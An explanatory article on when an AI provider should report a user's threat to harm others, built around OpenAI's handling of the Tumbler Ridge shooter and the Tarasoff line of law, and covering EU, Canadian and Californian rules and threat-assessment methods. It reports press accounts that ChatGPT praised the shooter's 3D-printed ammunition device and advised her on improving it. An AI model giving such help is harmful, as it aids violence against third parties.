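# When an AI assistant should escalate a user's stated threat to harm others

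## What escalation is and who decides on it

Escalation is any step beyond an ordinary reply that an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, or the company that runs it, takes in response to a user's threat to hurt someone. Asking the user in the chat what they mean to do is a small escalation, and reporting them to police is a large one. The company, or provider, holds the conversations and makes most of the decisions. A referral is a provider's report of a user's conversation to police or another state authority, made without a request from the state. For years, online platforms have had to decide whether to make referrals. The issue drew wide attention with chatbots in February 2026, when reporters learned that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had banned a future mass killer's account eight months before she attacked and had not told the police.

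### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged the account. Human reviewers then had to decide whether it had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer it to police. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the writings signaled real violence to come and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account, but its leaders decided not to contact the police.

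An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The company said it also weighs users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning". This wording is narrower, because a person can be a serious risk without describing a plan to a chatbot. OpenAI has since loosened its rule to allow for that.

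Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning banned users did not catch. The company found the account only after her name became public. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported about 25 injured. Mother Jones (2026) reported that OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days after the attack.

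O'Leary wrote her letter on 26 February, two days after a meeting with Canadian ministers. She promised a direct line to Canadian police and better detection of returning users. She conceded that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under its revised rule if it found the account today. That is weak evidence about the new rule, since by then it was public knowledge what the account's owner had done. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The local news site Tumbler RidgeLines (2026) published his letter in full. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as Turki reported in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026).

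Who made the decision is still disputed, though in every version everyone with a say worked for OpenAI. The Journal attributed it to OpenAI's leaders, while Fortune (2026), retelling the Journal's story, said the dozen staff decided among themselves. People who were at the school sued in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). One complaint makes the central claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but cannot yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that it was "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs took part.

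People may learn less from the chat logs than they hope. A federal judge in California ordered their release on 3 December 2026, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives, which are withheld for now. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives 8 December as the release date, so as of 5 December the public had only what the press had already obtained. Those press accounts report that ChatGPT's safeguards failed in some of the conversations. For the June 2025 decision, the logs can show at most what the reviewers had in front of them. Only internal records could show how the reviewers weighed it, and OpenAI is fighting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents on the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*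 (2026).

### The response levels

In June 2025 OpenAI went no further than a ban. Providers can also take milder or stronger steps. In the table, a classifier is a program that scores text for signs of a kind of content, such as violent planning.

| Response level | Who acts | What can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in the chat | The model | The model's next reply |
| End the chat | The model, or a classifier that cuts it off | The user opens a new chat |
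| Human review | A classifier picks the conversation and a human reviewer reads it | The reviewer can close the case, but has still read the chat |
| Account ban | A human reviewer, or an automated system in clear cases | The provider can restore the account |
| Alert to a contact | The provider, writing to a parent or to someone the user has named | A correction, though the contact still knows |
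| Referral to police | An investigator at the provider, often with lawyers or executives | Very little: the provider can correct its report, but police decide what to do with it |
| Warning to the target | Usually police, sometimes the provider | Nothing |

The first two levels don't require a human. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to distinguish fictional, historical, political or personal talk of violence from talk that may be dangerous, and to set limits when a conversation moves towards threats.

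People become involved at the third level. In January 2025, a soldier who had asked ChatGPT about explosives blew up a truck in Las Vegas. OpenAI then set up AutoInvestigator, a channel on its internal messaging system that shows automated alerts about worrying users, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Under OpenAI's August 2025 policy, quoted by Mother Jones, a small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning harm and can ban their accounts. If the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company "may" refer the case. The policy ruled out referring self-harm cases, to protect users' privacy.

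A ban is one of the easiest steps to get round. A threat assessment professional with decades of experience told Mother Jones of seeing people work around account bans and "keep going" many times. (Threat assessment is the practice of judging whether a person is moving towards violence, from behaviour and circumstances as well as words.) After a ban, the provider can no longer see what the user is doing unless it spots their next account. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought the Tumbler Ridge ban looked like a company limiting its own risk, though that is an outsider's guess and OpenAI would reject it. Whatever the motive, a ban takes a tool away from the user but does nothing for the person under threat.

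Escalation becomes much harder to reverse when the provider goes from banning the user to alerting a contact. Up to the ban, only the provider and the people who work for it know about the threat, and a user flagged by mistake loses some privacy and perhaps an account. After the alert, someone else knows too. Correcting the mistake won't make that person forget, and a police visit is even harder to undo.

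OpenAI typically refers 15 to 30 cases a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. With some 800 million weekly users, that is one referral a year for every 27 to 53 million users. Staff pressed for more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. The number of referrals alone doesn't show who was right, because nobody outside the company knows how many flagged users were dangerous.

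OpenAI volunteered account information to police after Tumbler Ridge and after a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Both reports fit the definition of a referral, but they came too late to prevent the violence and served investigations instead. Providers face the hard decisions before any violence has happened.

Warning the target is the rarest step, and police usually have to do it. A user may write only "my boss" or a first name, and the provider has no good way to find out who that is.

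### What the assistant says, what the provider does, what the state does

People arguing about Tumbler Ridge tend to confuse three questions: what ChatGPT said to Van Rootselaar, what OpenAI did with what it knew, and what Canadian police would have done with a report. Altman apologised for OpenAI not alerting the police. The press accounts of failing safeguards concern ChatGPT's replies, and would be just as troubling if OpenAI had called the RCMP on the first day.

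The three actors also work with different information. The model has the conversation and a few seconds. The provider has the account's history, some days to think and a staff, but it probably knows nothing of the user's life away from the platform. Police have powers, and they may have a file. In this case they did: officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. (Those were not the guns she used, authorities said.)

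The police already knew of her and the attack still happened, which suggests that a referral might have changed little. Mother Jones concluded that nobody can easily say whether a report would have prevented the attack, and Michael German, a former FBI agent, told the magazine that police have often failed to react properly to reports. But an officer who knew about the guns and the earlier visits would have read the June 2025 conversations with more alarm than a reviewer in California who knew of neither. Only a referral from OpenAI could have given the police those conversations.

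Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told the Times that company employees should not be the ones to decide which threats are credible. That is roughly the case for leaving the decision to police. Sean Zadig, the chief information security officer at Yahoo, described how a company can assess a threat itself by finding out where the user lives, what the user has posted elsewhere and whether the user has the means to carry it out. Zadig's team includes people with police backgrounds. Even so, Zadig conceded that a company is "not in the position to determine what's happening behind the keyboard", and concluded that it therefore has an ethical obligation to act.

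Marple is right about who holds the better information. Under the proposal, though, the provider still has to choose which flagged conversations to send, because police could not read them all. Even if it lowers the threshold for a referral, it has to set that threshold itself.

### False alarms, misses and the base rate

A false alarm is an escalation about someone who would not have attacked. A miss is a failure to escalate about someone who does attack. The base rate is the share of people in a group, such as users who voice a threat, who go on to attack.

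Whether a case counts as a miss or a false alarm depends on the response level. OpenAI's handling of Van Rootselaar in June 2025 was not a miss at the level of human review, because the classifier flagged the account and people read it, but it was a miss at the level of referral. A miss is also easier to identify than a false alarm, because it ends in an attack that investigators can trace back to the chat. A false alarm may never come to light, because if police visit someone and no attack follows, nobody can be sure whether they prevented an attack or troubled a harmless person.

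### How a chat differs from a post, a therapy session and a private message

Anyone who sees a public post can report it. Van Rootselaar left several public traces, including photographs of herself at a shooting range and a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting. Threat assessment professionals use the term leakage when someone tells a third party that they intend to attack, and prevention often depends on that third party speaking up. But in most cases, as Mother Jones pointed out, only the company can see a chat. The company mostly does not look at chats on business accounts, because the contracts promise clients control of their data. An industry source told the magazine that this was "often just a total blind spot". More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through such accounts.

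Marple said a chat offers more text to judge than a web search, which might consist of three words and no context. But people also write fiction and act out fantasies in chats, and researchers type in convincing threats to see how the assistant handles them.

Some users themselves compare chatbots to therapists. A Pittsburgh man who pleaded guilty to stalking and threatening 11 women had relied on ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend", according to court documents. A therapist, however, has training, knows who the patient is, and can compare a remark with months of earlier ones. The law also treats what a patient tells a therapist as confidential, within limits. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) warned that chats can feel just as private but lack that protection. Someone may therefore confide in a chatbot as fully as in a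 therapist.

A person who receives a private message can become alarmed, argue, or call the police, but usually no person reads a message to a chatbot unless something flags it. The chatbot also replies at length, at any hour. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, calls the result "facilitated fixation", in which vulnerable people look for validation of their feelings and come away with a plan of action they could not have made alone. Ringrose was describing cases that practitioners see, which would not include people who use a chatbot to calm down.

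Users seem to expect their chats to be as private as messages. Two users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. American law may not give chats the same protection as messages. OpenAI invoked the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed, but the judge found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

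## What the law requires and allows

Most of the law on threats disclosed in confidence concerns therapists. It grew out of a 1969 killing in Berkeley, California, and courts may soon have to decide how much of it applies to companies that run chatbots. For now, American law generally allows but does not require a provider to report a user who threatens others.

### Tarasoff v. Regents

Prosenjit Poddar was an outpatient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley. In August 1969 he told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and Moore wrote to the campus police asking for help. Officers detained Poddar, found him rational, and released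 him after he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered the copies and the therapy notes destroyed, and ruled out any further attempt to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff. Poddar moved into an apartment with her brother, near her home, and killed her on 27 October.

That is her parents' account. The trial court dismissed their suit without hearing evidence, so the question on appeal was whether they would have a case if all of it was true.

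The California Supreme Court ruled on this question twice. In its first ruling, *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974), Justice Mathew Tobriner wrote that doctors and therapists have a legal duty to give a warning when they decide, or should have decided, that it is essential to avert danger from a patient. He based this duty mainly on the relationship between therapist and patient. His second ground was that the "bungled attempt" to confine the patient, Poddar, may have put him off therapy and so made him more dangerous.

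In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court reheard the case and replaced the duty to warn with a broader duty to protect. The duty applies when a therapist determines, or should have determined by the standards of the profession, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else. The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. A warning is sometimes enough, but the therapist may have to call the police or take some other step.

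The court had to justify this because under the common law people generally have no duty to control what someone else does or to warn those in danger from it. Courts make an exception when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. Tobriner found such a relationship between therapist and patient. He compared it with older cases in which courts had held doctors liable to people who caught a disease that the doctor had failed to diagnose in a patient. The campus police had known about the threat and had held Poddar, but they had no special relationship with him or Tarasoff, so the court ruled that they owed her no such duty and were not liable.

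Although Moore, one of the therapists, had reported his patient to the police, the majority held that the parents could sue over the failure to warn. Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result but doubted that the law should require more than the call to the police.

The justices argued mostly about predicting violence. The American Psychiatric Association told the court that therapists who forecast violence are wrong more often than right. Tobriner replied that a therapist need only show the ordinary skill of the profession, and that a mistake visible only in hindsight does not prove negligence. Tobriner accepted the risk of needless warnings because warnings might save lives and, unlike confinement, leave the patient free. Tobriner also noted that the therapists in this case had predicted that Poddar would kill. Mosk agreed only with that last point, and wrote that the majority's rule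 led into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". Mosk would have limited the duty to therapists who do predict violence, and asked by what standards anyone could say that a therapist should have predicted it.

Justice William Clark, joined by one colleague, dissented outright. He thought a duty to warn would damage the trust patients need before they will seek help, speak openly or get better. Many patients make threats, but very few carry them out. Clark argued that psychiatrists who can't tell which patients will, and who risk a lawsuit by staying silent, will warn someone or commit the patient in every doubtful case. He cited an estimate that psychiatrists already locked up as many as twenty harmless people for each one who would have been violent. Under the new duty, he expected many more harmless patients to lose their treatment and some of them to become violent without it. He concluded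 that the ruling was "certain to result in a net increase in violence".

The majority had already conceded that patients carry out few of their threats and that therapists should not routinely reveal them. The remaining disagreement was over how much treatment the warnings would undermine, a factual question for which neither side had figures. Researchers have since looked for data on it.

### How statutes narrowed the duty

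California's legislature enacted Civil Code section 43.92 in 1985. Under its current wording, a psychotherapist can be sued for failing to predict a patient's violence or protect someone from it only if the patient has conveyed to the therapist a "serious threat of physical violence" against someone "reasonably identifiable". A therapist who has heard such a threat meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. In an amendment that took effect in 2013, the legislature renamed the "duty to warn and protect" the "duty to protect" and stated that nothing else had changed.

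The notes to the state's standard jury instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 503A. Psychotherapist's Duty to Protect Intended Victim From Patient's Threat*, describe the section as a limit on Tarasoff. That is a better reading than the one in some accounts, which treat the section as Tarasoff written into a statute. A therapist who misses every sign of danger in a patient who never voices a threat could have lost a lawsuit under the 1976 opinion but is immune under the statute. The duty now begins with something a patient communicates, so a court can start by asking whether the conversation took place, though somebody still has to judge whether the threat was serious.

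Courts have interpreted the wording with some flexibility. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a California appeal court held that the threat need not come directly from the patient. In that case, the patient's father had told the therapist about it. According to *Back to the Past in California*, the statute's drafters meant a warning to be only one way of meeting the duty. However, the earlier wording said the duty "shall be discharged by" reasonable efforts to pass on the threat, which was easy to read as an order to warn.

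California therapists have a separate duty that is much more like a provider's referral. Within 24 hours, they must give the police the name of any patient who makes such a threat, according to *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence*, from the therapists' association CAMFT. A therapist can comply without deciding whether the patient will act, and the state has a definite use for the report, which is to keep guns out of the patient's hands.

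Other states set their own rules, and legal scholars disagree about how many impose a duty at all. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) compares a 2002 survey by Herbert and colleagues with a 2012 survey by Griffin Edwards. The latest count is in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026) by Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University.

| Survey | States where a therapist must warn or protect | States where a therapist may disclose a threat | States with no rule |
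|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues, 2002 | 27 | 9 | 13 |
| Edwards, 2012 | 33 | 11 | 6 |
| Lior, 2026 | 29 | 17 | 4 |

Part of the gap comes from how states were classified. Courts in Alabama and Georgia had said they would follow Tarasoff in the right case. Edwards counted this as a duty, while Herbert and colleagues counted it as no guidance. The drop from 33 to 29 is therefore weak evidence that states are retreating from the duty.

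States also differ in what triggers the duty. Most states with a mandatory duty require an identifiable victim, and most require an imminent threat, meaning one the patient is likely to carry out very soon. Johnson and colleagues found that clinical writers interpret "imminent" as anything from a few days to several months. Some of those writers advise therapists to focus less on timing and more on whether the patient has shown the capacity to carry out the threat. OpenAI's June 2025 rule also depends on whether a threat is "imminent," so it is ambiguous in the same way.

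Therapists in the permissive states are in roughly the position of an AI company today. The law protects them if they disclose a threat, but a victim's family may still sue them if they don't. In a state with no rule, a therapist can face a lawsuit either way, because the patient may sue over a disclosure. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* mentions a psychiatrist who gave a warning and was found liable for breach of confidentiality.

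When there is time, Johnson and colleagues recommend talking to the patient before reporting the threat. Therapists who did this said the warning had helped the relationship or left it unharmed, while those who warned without discussing it reported damage. These were the therapists' own impressions, and those who talked first may have had calmer patients.

### Whether the duty should reach AI companies

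Lior argues that a version of the duty should apply to AI companies. On this view, the principle behind Tarasoff is that someone who has special knowledge of a serious threat, and can do something about it, may have to act. An AI company can be in that position. Therapists' main reason for staying silent is that ethical codes and legal privilege require them to keep confidences, but these rules hardly bind AI companies. A duty to protect would also have a practical advantage, because courts could decide the familiar question of whether a company was careless and put off the harder question of whether a chatbot is a defective product.

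Weak privacy law makes a duty to report easier to impose, but it doesn't reduce the harm that reports do to the people who confided. Clark worried that patients would hold things back, and what people say depends on who they expect will hear it. Users can expect privacy even when the law never promised it.

In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior would limit the duty to report to when an automated system has flagged a user and humans have reviewed the case, starting with the most serious and credible threats. Lior raises most of the objections that follow and does not claim to have answered all of them.

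OpenAI could compare itself to the campus police, who knew of the threat and briefly detained Poddar but owed Tarasoff no duty because they had no special relationship with either person. A ChatGPT user only accepts terms of service, whereas a patient enters the care of a professional who can try to have him confined. But the California Supreme Court expressly left open whether a foreseeable danger could be enough by itself to create a duty. It also treated duties as conclusions of policy, which courts reach by weighing factors such as foreseeability, moral blame and the burden on the defendant. A provider may have heard far more from a user than the police heard from Poddar. A court could find a duty here, but it would be making new law.

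Plaintiffs can try to avoid this problem by arguing that the chatbot added to the danger. The rule that nobody has to control other people protects bystanders, but a company whose product helped the attacker did more than stand by. The Canadian Press, summarising articles in Mother Jones, reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on making it work better. If the logs confirm this, the plaintiffs may need Tarasoff less. A duty to report matters most where the chatbot did not add to the danger but the company knew about it.

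A plaintiff might also reuse the "bungled attempt" argument from 1974, but would have to show that OpenAI's ban made Van Rootselaar more dangerous. Nothing public suggests that it did.

The court measured therapists against the standards of their profession, but people who review chats have no licence, common training or accepted practice for a court to measure them against. Mosk's question about standards is therefore harder to answer for them than it was for psychiatrists. That may not matter in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The plaintiffs in one set of suits allege that OpenAI's investigators did judge the threat credible and that others in the company overruled them, which is close to what Tarasoff's parents alleged about Moore and Powelson. If the plaintiffs prove this, the court would not need to decide what a competent reviewer should have seen, and the facts would fit even Mosk's narrower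 rule. OpenAI denies the allegation of overruling.

Poddar's target was identifiable, but many people who talk about violence to a chatbot mention no target. Nobody has reported that Van Rootselaar named a person she meant to kill, so a California therapist who had heard the same things from a patient might have had no duty under section 43.92. Requiring an identifiable target makes sense for a warning, because somebody has to receive it. It makes less sense for a referral, because police can visit a user without knowing whom the user had in mind. A rule for providers could reasonably require a target for warnings but not for referrals.

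A therapist sees dozens of patients, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and Lior expects that reviewers looking for real threats among them would raise many false alarms. American law already imposes a reporting duty at this scale. Online providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to a national clearinghouse, whether or not the danger is immediate. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of that system by Grossman and colleagues, which documented low-quality reports and overloaded police. Reports of threats would probably be worse, because threats take more interpretation than illegal images, which reviewers can usually recognise on sight.

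Requiring companies to scan at scale also raises a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but doesn't stop a company from scanning its own service. If a statute required scanning, defendants could argue that the company was searching on the government's behalf. Lior gives this as one reason to keep the duty narrow.

If this narrow duty begins when a human reads a flagged chat, a company can avoid it by having nobody read flagged chats. Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness of that kind, but the problem could arise even in the case Lior uses to show why the duty is needed. That case is a lawsuit over the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas, who had become attached to Google's Gemini chatbot. The suit alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. If no employee read any of those flags,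 Lior's duty would never have begun, and Google would have faced less legal risk than if an employee had read one.

The 1976 Tarasoff opinion covered dangers that a therapist should have recognized, but California's legislature later removed most of that duty. Therapists can't avoid hearing their patients, whereas an AI company can decide how much of its users' conversations to review, and could avoid a narrow duty to report by reviewing less. Such a duty would therefore work only if the company also had to have someone review what its classifiers flag.

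### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The lawsuits may settle some of this. Thirty new plaintiffs joined in September 2026, bringing the claims against OpenAI and Altman to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The suits, filed in federal court in California, mainly allege that OpenAI was negligent in not telling the police about Van Rootselaar's chats. Eby said that the new suits came about because OpenAI had walked away from mediation, and that the province intended to join the litigation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Within three weeks British Columbia had also sued over the same failure to notify the authorities, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

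OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports its argument that the cases belong in British Columbia. OpenAI argued that the shooting raises questions about the province's policing, mental-health care, gun rules and schools, that the witnesses and records are there, and that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's. The last point is awkward because the province is a plaintiff in the California court.

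If OpenAI wins on this ground, the ruling will settle only where the trial should be held. The plaintiffs could start again in British Columbia, where the law might be different. Tarasoff does not bind Canadian courts. The best-known Canadian case on dangerous confidences is *Smith v. Jones* (1999), in which the Supreme Court of Canada let a psychiatrist reveal an accused man's plan to kill prostitutes in Vancouver, although the psychiatrist had learned of it while working for the man's lawyer. The court required a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. The inclusion of groups would help plaintiffs whose attacker had a school in mind. But the ruling permits disclosure without requiring it, so the plaintiffs would again be asking for new law on the main question.

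The only significant ruling reported so far is the 3 December order to release the chat logs. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation among its reasons for keeping them sealed, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley noted that neither the province nor the RCMP had asked for secrecy. She called ChatGPT's replies to someone who said she was a minor with mental-health problems "a central issue in these cases", which suggests that those replies will matter as well as the missing report. The Canadian Press's 5 December article on the order mentions no decision on the motions to dismiss or on whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

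A court that found a duty would still have to decide whether a report would have made a difference. Both sides will probably cite the RCMP's earlier visits to Van Rootselaar's home as evidence.

### The Stored Communications Act

A provider with no duty to report a threat still needs to know whether it may report one. In the United States, the main statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which bars companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications from disclosing their contents, with a list of exceptions. Under the emergency exception, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8), a provider may give contents to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" to any person requires disclosure without delay. The exception permits disclosure but does not require it.

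Congress wrote the Act with email and rented computing in mind, and whether it covers conversations with a machine is unclear. Cheon and colleagues leave the question open and use the exception only as a benchmark. In a dispute over sealing, Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies. That finding was about OpenAI's arguments, and another court could reach a different answer on a fuller record.

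Whether the Act covers ChatGPT hardly matters in a clear emergency, because the emergency exception would allow the report anyway. It matters more for vaguer threats. Since Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI has been willing to refer people who seem dangerous even if they haven't described an imminent plan. If the Act covers ChatGPT, some of those referrals may not be emergencies that require disclosure "without delay", and OpenAI would need another exception. One covers users who have consented. Another covers contents that a provider came across inadvertently and that appear to relate to a crime, but that is hard to claim when OpenAI used a classifier to search for such chats.

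OpenAI has told the court that the Act should weigh against releasing the logs. It could also argue in its defence that, if the Act applied in June 2025 and OpenAI honestly saw no emergency, the law barred it from sending the chats to anyone. The plaintiffs would reply that the exception depends on what the provider believed, and that OpenAI's own investigators believed the threat was credible.

Read literally, the emergency exception does not cover sending the contents of a chat to the RCMP, because the Act defines a governmental entity as an agency of the United States, a state or a local government. On that reading, OpenAI would have to go through an American agency such as the FBI, or rely on the user's consent. The direct line to Canadian police that O'Leary promised in February 2026 may need another legal basis.

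Above that minimum, American law leaves the choice to the company. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Christakis, who observed that providers make these decisions privately and at scale, under rules written for email, and mostly don't disclose their criteria, number of reports or error rates.

### Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act

European law comes closest to imposing a duty. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, applies when a hosting provider becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. The crime may have already happened, be under way or be likely to happen. The provider must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. Article 18 has applied to hosting providers of every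 size since February 2024.

Article 18 goes well beyond the American rules. The provider must report a suspected threat, even if no attack is imminent and no victim can be identified. If Article 18 had applied to the Van Rootselaar account, OpenAI would have struggled to claim that it had no suspicion, because some of its own staff wanted to call the police.

It is uncertain whether Article 18 applies to chatbots. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. ChatGPT's replies fit this definition poorly because OpenAI's model writes them. The user's messages fit better because the user types them and the service keeps them in a history that the user can reopen. OpenAI could still argue that people come to ChatGPT for answers and that storage is incidental. The case for coverage is fairly strong for threats, because the user writes them, but weaker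 if they appear in a temporary chat that the user has asked the company not to keep. A provider with European users would be unwise to assume that Article 18 doesn't apply.

The Act also forbids member states to impose a general monitoring obligation on providers, so Article 18 has the same gap as Lior's narrow duty. The duty starts only when the provider becomes aware of a possible threat, and the provider has a good deal of control over whether it does.

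### Canada's rules and California's bill

Canada's federal privacy law for companies lets them report a threat in two situations. If a company has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is about to commit a crime, it may tell a government institution on its own initiative. In an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security, it may disclose personal information to anyone who needs it because of the emergency, but it must inform the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay. American law has no such requirement for emergency reports. Telling users that they had been reported would make a provider's mistakes easier to discover, but it might provoke someone dangerous before the police arrived.

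Neither provision requires a company to report. Parliament considered a broader Online Harms Act, Bill C-63, in 2024, but it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The bill targeted social media and would have covered private chats with an assistant poorly, if at all. After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers got OpenAI to promise changes by letter, but the company could revise those promises.

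California already regulates "companion chatbots", a term that state law defines broadly enough to include general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Under a 2025 law, SB 243, an operator must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis line. The law does not address users who threaten other people. AB 1988, a bill Assembly member Pellerin introduced in 2026, would cover such threats under the term "credible crisis expression". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) defines this as a statement that reasonably indicates, in context and not by keywords alone, an "intent or desire" to harm oneself or others.

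After the first such statement, the chatbot would have to show a warning, urge the user to seek human help and give the number of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. After a second such statement within 72 hours, it would have to stop replying until a human moderator had read the exchange, chosen a response under the operator's published policy and written down the reasons. The moderator could lift the pause, or suspend or cancel the account. The bill would also allow, but not require, the moderator to notify "any appropriate contacts or authorities".

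This adds the duty to review flags that Lior's proposal lacks, because an operator that left flags unread would also leave users locked out. The trigger is much broader than the one in section 43.92, since a desire to hurt someone is enough and the user need not identify a victim. A trigger this broad is easier to defend when the first consequence is an on-screen message.

The drafters clearly had suicide in mind. Pellerin's statement in support refers to "credible expressions of suicidal intent", the warning would direct someone who has threatened an ex-wife to a suicide line, and operators would report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The committee's analysis describes no deadline for the moderator and no training requirement. A user whose chatbot is paused can also switch to another one, so the pause may prevent the provider from monitoring a dangerous person, just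 as a ban does.

When the committee took up AB 1988 on 16 April 2026, the bill still had to pass that committee and then go to the Health Committee. The legislature's two-year session has since ended, so by December the bill had either become law or lapsed, and anyone writing a policy for California users would need to check which. The bill would have changed little in June 2025, because people at OpenAI read the flagged conversations then. It would have added a warning, a pause and a written reason, but OpenAI could still have decided not to call the police.

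## Judging whether a stated threat is serious

Under California's section 43.92, a threat has to be serious before a therapist must act on it, and under OpenAI's June 2025 rule it had to be credible. Neither includes a method for judging whether a threat meets its standard. Threat assessors have worked on this problem since the 1990s, mostly by studying assassins and school shooters after their attacks. Their methods assume an investigator who can interview the person, question the family and look for a weapon, so a reviewer who has only a chat can use only some of them.

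### Making a threat and posing one

A person makes a threat by expressing an intention to hurt someone, and poses a threat if they are willing and able to attack or are getting closer to that point. Fein and colleagues (1995) wrote that many people who make threats do not pose one, and that some people who pose a threat never make one.

The best-known evidence is a US Secret Service study of all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent person in the United States between 1949 and 1996, or to have come close, for instance by approaching with a weapon. None of the 43 who attacked had sent the target a direct threat, according to *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000). About two-thirds of the 83 had talked or written about attacking, but to relatives, friends and colleagues, or in a diary.

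These figures make direct threats look safer than they are. Police investigate people who threaten a president, and Fein and Vossekuil thought that a prompt response may have stopped many of them from attacking. Anyone stopped early enough would not have appeared in the study. Public figures are also a special case. *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) notes that direct threats predict violence better the closer the relationship between the two people. A threat against a former wife therefore deserves more weight than the same threat against a senator.

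Matthew Livelsberger, the soldier who blew up a truck in Las Vegas, posed a danger but made no threat in the messages that have been made public. The Star reported that five days before the explosion, he asked ChatGPT about an explosive, how much of it he could legally buy, where he could get supplies on his route, and which phones he could activate without giving personal information. He did not mention hurting anyone in those questions, so a classifier that looked only for threatening language would probably have missed them.

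### The FBI's three levels

*The School Shooter* (O'Toole, 2000) sets out the FBI's scheme for grading threats, which draws on 18 school shootings and about 25 years of casework. A low-level threat is vague, implausible or short of detail. One example is a student who promises to set off hundreds of pounds of plutonium in the school auditorium the next day. A medium-level threat suggests some thought about how to carry out the attack, and perhaps a rough place and time, but shows no strong sign of preparation. A high-level threat is direct, specific and plausible, and suggests that the person has taken concrete steps, such as practising with a weapon or watching the victim. An example is someone who says he will shoot the principal at eight the next morning, when the principal is alone in the office, and names the gun he has. O'Toole expected high-level threats to need the police almost every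 time.

Strong emotion in a threat is a poor guide to how serious it is. O'Toole knew of no established link between how intense a threat sounds and whether its author carries it out. A reviewer can learn little from capital letters and curses beyond the user's mood.

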